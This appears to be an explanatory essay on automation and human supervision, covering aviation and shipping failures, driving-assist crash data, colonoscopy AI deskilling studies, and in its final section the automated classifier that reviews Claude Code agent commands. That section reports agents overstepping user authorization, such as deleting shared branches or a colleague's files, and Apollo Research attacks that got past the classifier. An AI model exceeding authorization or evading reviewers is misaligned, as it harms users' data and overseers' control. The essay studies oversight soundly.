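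A controller had one more chance to prevent the crash. He saw on the radar display that the aircraft was too low, and asked the crew how things were "coming along". He knew that the display sometimes briefly showed a wrong altitude, and he didn't mention the height. The crew answered without realising that anything was wrong with their altitude.

Wiener and Curry describe an earlier silent failure of the same kind, in which the autopilot of a Pan American Boeing 707 disengaged while the aircraft was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic. The crew didn't act until the aircraft was in a steep spiral, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. They survived mainly because they had started much higher than the crew near Miami.

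In June 1995, nobody on the bridge of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* noticed for 34 hours that its navigation unit had lost its satellite signal. The ship had left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people aboard, and within about an hour the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from compass heading and speed and cannot detect drift caused by wind or current. It beeped briefly and showed "DR" on a small screen. The ship was 17 miles off course when it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

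The ship's autopilot had an alarm that should have caught the error. It was designed to sound if the satellite unit's position was too far from the autopilot's own estimate. But the satellite unit and the autopilot were now using the same compass and speed readings, so their positions agreed even though both were wrong. A second alarm, for shallow water, was set to a depth of zero. The officers could have compared the satellite position with the ship's separate radio navigation receiver, which was working, but they didn't.

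They also interpreted evidence to fit the wrong position. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar roughly where he expected one and assumed it was the right buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automated bridge system, poor training and faults in the system's design. The ship needed a check that didn't depend on the failed satellite signal, so more alarms of the same kind would not have helped. The altimeter incident at 11,000 feet ended better because the crew had an independent check.

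In August 1987 Northwest Airlines Flight 255, an MD-82, took off from Detroit without its flaps and slats extended. These movable parts of the wing provide extra lift at low speed. The plane crashed just after leaving the ground, killing 154 of the 155 people aboard and two on the ground. The pilots had not completed the taxi checklist, which included the flaps. A spoken warning should have sounded, but the warning system had no electrical power, and the NTSB could not establish why.

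A Spanair MD-82 crashed in much the same way at Madrid in 2008, also without a warning, killing 154 people. Either the crew's flap check or a working warning can prevent such a crash, so the aircraft is in danger only when both fail. A crew that relies on the warning instead of the checklist has only one protection.

A device that acts automatically can also start an accident. Some twin-engine propeller aircraft have a system that detects a loss of power during take-off and turns the failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It is meant to keep a hurried pilot from shutting down the wrong engine. In 1979 a broken hose triggered the system on the right engine of a Swift Aire Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, although that engine was working. The crew then shut down the left engine by mistake, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. Wiener and Curry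 point out that the device had set off the error it was supposed to prevent. Nobody investigates the take-offs on which such a device helps, so the crash doesn't show that it does more harm than good.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators usually have good evidence of what happened in an accident, but much less of what would have happened without the automated monitor. The Detroit pilots might have been less careful with the checklist because they trusted the warning. Equally, a late change of runway might have distracted them, and they would have forgotten the flaps even in an aircraft without a warning. The cockpit voice recorder captured their conversation, but pilots seldom say why they have not done something.

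Accident reports also leave out the flights on which a warning worked. If a take-off warning saves 100 crews and then fails once, the crash gets a long official report, while the 100 successes may leave no public record. The database that Porter and Loomis used only partly corrects for this, because reporting is voluntary and some crews may not want to describe a narrow escape.

Even a large set of accidents can mislead if nobody knows how many flights faced the same risk. Khatwa and Roelen (1997), in *Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents*, studied 156 fatal crashes from 1988 to 1994. Of the 108 aircraft whose equipment they could identify, 81 (75 percent) had no ground-proximity warning.

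The share of crashed aircraft without the warning is strong evidence for it only if a much smaller share of similar flights also had none. If 75 percent of similar flights had none, aircraft without it would be crashing no more often than the rest, but if only 20 percent had none, they would be crashing about 12 times as often. Khatwa and Roelen had hoped to calculate such risks but could not get enough information about flights that didn't crash. Many of the aircraft without a warning belonged to small operators, whose crashes could have had other causes, such as a single pilot flying with little experience of bad weather.

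Khatwa and Roelen also list other changes that may have reduced terrain crashes since the 1970s, including wider radar coverage, better training and improved approach lighting. A before-and-after comparison counts any effect of these changes as an effect of the warning. Cars allow a better test because millions of similar vehicles, some with a system and some without, use the same roads in the same years.

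### Partial driving automation

Partial driving automation makes the driver a supervisor. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centering steers. If machines drove better than people, cars with this equipment should crash less than cars with only emergency braking and other backup systems.

In an early study, HLDI (2019), a research institute funded by American insurers, reported signs that Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that in later data, claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and emergency braking, but adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further benefit.

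Insurance records could not establish how partial automation affects crashes. According to Automotive Dive, they didn't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so they mixed motorway crashes with low-speed crashes on residential streets, where partial automation would probably be off.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) also used police crash reports, which give the type of road. On motorways and similar roads, Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often per mile than those with only emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which steers a car back when it starts to leave its lane. But they also crashed less often on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or below, where drivers would seldom use the system.

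ProPILOT Assist can hardly have prevented crashes while it was off. More likely, the people who bought the better-equipped cars were safer drivers or used their cars differently. These differences could also explain some or all of the benefit on motorways. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant difference between cars with partial automation and those with only lane departure prevention.

The 2025 data from PARTS show a similar pattern. Cars that warned of a lane departure and could steer back had 5.3 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, and cars that also had lane centering had 4.4 percent fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2 and 10.6 percent, respectively. Adding lane centering therefore made no clear difference. A lane departure warning without steering had no significant effect.

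| System | Crashes counted | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Lane departure warning and steering back | One car leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| The same, plus lane centering | One car leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

The last two rows give a fairer comparison of a backstop with supervised automation, because they differ mainly in whether the car can also steer continuously. The gap between 49 and 4 percent doesn't measure the difference between the two approaches, because the figures concern different kinds of crash and because one backstop, steering the car back into its lane, also has a small effect.

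Even that comparison is weak evidence of how well lane centering works when drivers use it, because PARTS didn't know when it was on. If lane centering is on in only a tenth of the situations where cars would otherwise leave the road, even a perfect system would prevent at most a tenth of those crashes. Most cars with partial automation also have emergency braking, so adaptive cruise control may have few rear-end crashes left to prevent.

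David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). This is a fair reading of the crash evidence, which is strong for emergency braking but unconvincing for partial automation. But that evidence doesn't show that drivers supervise badly. The system might prevent some crashes while inattention causes about as many others, or it might have little effect either way. To find out which, researchers would need to know when the system was on and compare the same drivers on the same roads with and without it.

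## Loss of skill and the difficulty of taking over

People who supervise an automated factory or power station may go months without controlling it themselves, whereas a driver who uses lane centering on the motorway still has to steer by hand in town. When the supervisors do have to take over, something has usually gone wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why they may then do badly. Her paper contains little data, but it influenced much of the later research. According to Strauch (2017), in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, about 1,800 works had cited it by November 2016.

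### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when conditions are abnormal. Designers may automate such a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, yet they leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest part of the job.

Operators also get less practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make a few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner. An odd reading is then hard to interpret, because the cause could be a fault in the plant or the operator's own misjudged adjustment.

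Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, a control system may keep refilling it, so the level looks normal until the system can no longer compensate. The operator then takes over a plant that is already close to failure. This requires more skill than usual, and the operator is likely to have lost some of that skill.

### Manual skill, knowledge of the situation and judgement

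Someone who takes over from a machine may have lost manual skill, may not know what is happening, or may be unable to judge what to do. Researchers measure these problems in different ways.

Researchers can test manual skill by taking away an automated aid and seeing how well people do without it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes such a test with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students diagnosed and managed faults by hand. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended what to do, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. When the students had to work without an aid again, only those who had used the most automated one had difficulty. But all the students had only just learned the task, so the experiment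 can't show how years without practice affect an expert.

People can lose track of a situation without losing any skill. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has no time for that. Researchers can measure this kind of knowledge by pausing a simulation and asking people what is going on, or by testing whether they notice a fault. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

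Judgement depends on knowing how the process behaves, and Bainbridge thought that people acquire and keep this knowledge only by using it. She compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone never thought about again after passing the exam. Researchers can test judgement by giving people unfamiliar faults to diagnose without help. Written procedures can't fully replace judgement because they can't cover every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence.

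### Pilots

Airline pilots seem to keep their manual skills better than their judgement. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

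*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), by contrast, concluded that automation had eroded manual skill. Both findings could be true, since pilots may fly less precisely than they once did and still fly well enough. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so their results show which skills were weak but not how far each had declined. Strauch, who had worked at the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that a lack of manual practice played a role in an aviation accident.

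### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test, because the same doctors may work with an AI aid on one day and without it on the next. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor misses, so this figure depends on the patients as well as on the doctor.

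Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021 in a trial where the date determined whether the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

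The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before they had the AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was no better than before they had it.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If this explanation is right, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with 28 years of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognize an adenoma, but they could easily fall into the habit of waiting for the computer to flag one.

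A change in the patients could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which left the clinics free to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen both with and without AI, and it did. In a trial, the same AI device raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland, doctors working without it would have found adenomas in about 21 percent of the later patients, close to the 22.4 percent they did find. These figures are what one would expect if only the patients had changed. Adjusting for age and sex may not have removed this problem, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

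The study also found no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was about 0.06 per procedure in both periods. The doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards, but these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors may redirect their effort when they work with AI. They might spend less of it scanning each image and more of it exposing hidden parts of the bowel. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is possible, but the Polish study didn't measure where the doctors' effort went. In their answer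 to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two coauthors said that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and that trials still had to determine whether the effect was genuine.

### Later colonoscopy studies

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.

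| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. AI hadn't helped these doctors, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

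Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The two studies also counted different things, so if the Polish doctors were missing only very small adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not have picked up a similar loss.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' skill at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. They analyzed 4,712 procedures over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. But the experience doctors ordinarily gain over that time could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed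 the results, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by directing their attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem with using the AI rather than a lasting loss of skill. The hospital didn't assign patients to rooms at random, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

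So far, only the Polish study provides direct evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI, and its result has another plausible explanation. Sánchez found no other direct evidence in a review published in October 2026.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit. In most of them, the same doctors work both with and without AI, and using it may make them perform worse without it. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided this problem by comparing whole facilities run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 facilities that received AI devices, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97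 that didn't. The devices therefore seem to have added about 4.9 percentage points, even when compared with doctors whose facilities didn't have them.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether people cope worse with a failure when they have delegated more of the task. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given step or also takes over later steps, for example by choosing an action as well as analyzing the information.

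For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems by degree of automation and calculated how closely performance followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked, so people generally did better with more of it. After the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, so they generally did worse if they had been using more automation. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The drop in performance after a breakdown seemed most likely to appear when the automation went beyond analyzing information and chose the action.

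The evidence for the second half of the trade-off is fairly weak. It comes from only nine of the experiments, and the p-value of 0.031 is from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The individual results also conflict. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which people coped better with a complete failure after using a system that acted unless they vetoed it. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, although differences in time pressure make the result hard to interpret.

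Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and that these four gave little support for the trade-off. They added an early result from their own work with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full control-room simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures did not change their routine performance or workload, but it improved their awareness of the situation, which should have got worse according to the lumberjack effect.

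This is a good reason not to assume that results from students apply to a nuclear control room. But Jamieson and Skraaning gave no figure for how the operators performed after the automation failed. Of the five experiments they listed, only Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers reported one, and it found no effect. One such result is very little evidence that professionals are immune.

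One of the other experiments, by Sarter and Schroeder, suggests that they are not. It tested airline pilots with two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Jamieson and Skraaning listed only the result for routine performance, which improved with more automation. But as Manzey and colleagues describe it, the pilots did worse when an aid was wrong than when they had no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended an action. This pattern matches what the lumberjack effect predicts, except that the pilots were following bad advice rather than taking over from a system that had stopped.

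David Kaber acknowledged that models based on levels of automation make imprecise predictions, but thought designers should keep them until they had something better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model with poor predictions isn't much use to a designer, and that after 65 years it was time to consider abandoning the approach. According to a report they cited, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them, because pilots combine features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in ways that don't fit on a single scale.

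Christopher Wickens, who had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

The trade-off is plausible, but nobody can yet use it to predict how much worse a trained crew will perform with a particular system. It is also little help in understanding the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, because students who learned a task a few hours earlier have no long-established skill to lose. Their difficulties after a failure probably come mostly from not knowing what is happening.

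### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill to automation matters more when a person must take over immediately. Few people who own a washing machine could wash a week's clothes well by hand, but if the machine breaks they have time to find a launderette. A pilot whose autopilot fails has no time to find somebody else to land the aircraft.

The time available also determines whether skill helps. Bainbridge argued that the response to a failure that develops within a few seconds has to be automatic, because people can't take over in time. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People who have several minutes may be able to work out what is happening. Frequent practice matters most when they have less time, because a well-learned response can hold the process steady while they think.

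The harm from lost skill also depends on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose that AI caused the whole decline in Poland, so that doctors who are used to it find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients when it is off. Suppose also that it adds 4.9 percentage points when it is on, as in the American study. If a clinic does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and the AI is out of order for 200 of them, doctors will find adenomas in 12 fewer of those 200 patients and in about 480 more of the other 9,800. The AI would have to be off for about 45 percent of procedures before the loss outweighed the gain. This calculation combines results from very different patients and counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one, but it suggests that a real loss of skill can be a small problem if the machine is nearly always available.

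People may also need a skill to judge whether the machine is right. A firm that translates its safety leaflets by computer may never again need an employee to translate one. But if nobody at the firm can read Polish, it won't notice when the Polish leaflet's instructions wrongly say to leave the power on.

Operators who keep their skills may still be unable to check a computer's decisions. Bainbridge pointed out that companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow every step in real time, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. When the operator and the computer disagree, the operator may have no way of knowing which is wrong.

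Even judging whether a result is acceptable takes experience, which people may have gained by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether later generations of doctors will lack skills in this way, because neither tested doctors who had used AI from their first day. The less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining the trial, and the Japanese study excluded procedures done by novices.

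## AI agents: human approval compared with automated review

Programmers increasingly give a whole task to an AI agent and supervise it instead of writing the code themselves. The agent can do damage, for example by deleting files someone still needs or publishing a password. Its actions need to be checked, and since 2026 another AI program has often done this instead of the user.

### Approval prompts

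An AI agent shows an approval prompt to get a person's permission for its next action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally showed one before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The agent waits for the user's answer before acting, so the user directly controls each step.

A developer may see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, and users approve 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

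Users' settings are better evidence. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Without an automated reviewer, many of these users would have had no review.

### How the automated reviewer works

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews commands in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

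According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve a bad command, and the contents because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. The drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't check where the number came from.

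Routine actions such as reading a file skip the classifier. For the commands it reviews, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking. If the quick answer is to block, it reasons about the command at more length before deciding. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4 percent. But adding the second step raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

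Anthropic designed the classifier to block commands that permanently destroy data, send private information elsewhere, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. It also has to judge what the user has authorized. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

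When automated review blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

This makes false alarms much less harmful than they are in a hospital. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified at the error rates above. A nurse might well learn to ignore an alarm that was wrong that often, but the agent can't ignore the classifier, and after a mistaken block it usually only has to try again.

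Asking the user to approve commands after the classifier keeps blocking them doesn't help catch a dangerous command that the classifier allows. When the prompts return, the user may have been away for an hour and have little idea what the agent has been doing. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty when an alarm called them back. But the agent waits for an answer, so the user has time to find out.

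The 17 percent figure comes from 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Somebody had noticed every one of those cases, and the classifier may do better or worse on mistakes that nobody notices. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

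Users can return to approval prompts with a keystroke, and those who had already chosen a different default could keep it. The decision is therefore easy to reverse, which meets half of the condition that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio set for the corridor lights. It is less clear that users took part in the decision, which is the other half, because Anthropic made the choice and many people never change a default.

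### The planted commands

Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. A study it later ran suggests such people are rare. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

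The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
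| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the testers alone.

The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They stopped 15 percent of the commands it blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of six.

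The testers made their decisions without the classifier's help. People who know that a classifier is also checking will probably look less carefully, but these testers caught so few commands that less careful review could have let through at most six more.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the vigilance decrement, and someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect another. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than how long they had been working.

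A bigger weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose own customer records were at risk might read more carefully, and would know which files mattered. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier trained to recognise dangerous commands. A command that looks ordinary but deletes the wrong person's work would be harder for the classifier to catch, and perhaps easier for the project's owner. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

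These are good reasons not to treat 13.6 percent as the detection rate of developers in general. But to match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many obviously dangerous commands as the testers did, and the study's limits seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

A company can also correct a classifier once for all its users. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. When tested on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Training people has been less effective. In the flight simulator experiments, teaching students about automation bias did not reduce their omission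 errors.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model then graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting records from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

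These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, mostly for minor things. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have involved serious harm, even though the percentages favor auto mode. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work or better habits. The result is consistent with the tester study but adds only a little evidence.

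### Do people use the attention they save?

Automating the small checks could free people to think about bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of requests to approve an action, but 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. People seem to treat a plan as a real decision, though rejecting one is also the normal way to ask for changes, because the menu has an option to keep planning and tell the agent what to alter. Many of those rejections may therefore be requests for revisions rather than caught mistakes.

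The 39 percent figure also does not show that people study plans more closely once the prompts are gone. Testing that would require comparing how many faults people notice in plans with and without prompts. They would plausibly notice more without prompts, since people in the Navy experiments did better at their other tasks when a computer took over one of them.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares new and experienced users, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is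 interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded instead from the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both conclusions fit the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but 91 percent of turns still ran without one. A person who approves every step has less need to interrupt, since they can say no at the next prompt. Experienced users may therefore have switched from rejecting steps to interrupting the agent, without stopping it more often overall.

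Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in roughly 3 percent of turns.

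The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users, and they may have been more willing to let Claude Code run from the start. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after September 19, 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time of the study required about five sessions a day.

Evidence from other agents built on Anthropic's models is less encouraging. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. One would expect the opposite if people saved their attention for what mattered most, although approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

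The agent can also direct people's attention by asking them questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user could then lose the chance to make some of the larger decisions as well as the small ones.

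### Limits that nobody has stated

An automated reviewer can't enforce a limit it hasn't been given. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests in which the goal was clear but the user hadn't specified exactly what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Of the changes that exceeded what the user had authorized, 81.0 percent went ahead anyway. Ji and colleagues chose these requests for their ambiguity, and say that their figure doesn't contradict the 17 percent that Anthropic measured in ordinary work.

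Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same requests to find out why automated reviewers do so badly on them (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code and later versions of Claude Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range of work, without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes to delete a colleague's as well, and the reviewer approves.

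The three reviewers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the forbidden actions. They also blocked permitted actions, and barely distinguished between the two. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, blocked 46 percent of the forbidden actions and 37 percent of the permitted ones.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict on the commands that reached the second review step, and Claude Code blocks any command without a verdict. In another set of tasks, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted actions.

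The main problem was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that made them forbidden appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits (for example, that the agent may delete only files belonging to a particular person and project), the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. Mistaken blocks fell to 2 or 3 percent.

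The agents also behaved differently when the limits were stated. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an action that exceeded them. Claude Code left everything in the correct state in 94 percent of tasks, up from 25 percent.

Real users would gain less than this, because the added sentences came from the answer key and were therefore complete, while people writing their own instructions will forget some limits. Stating the limits also didn't remove every error. The Codex reviewer sometimes rated an action as poorly authorized and approved it anyway, apparently because it rated the potential harm as low.

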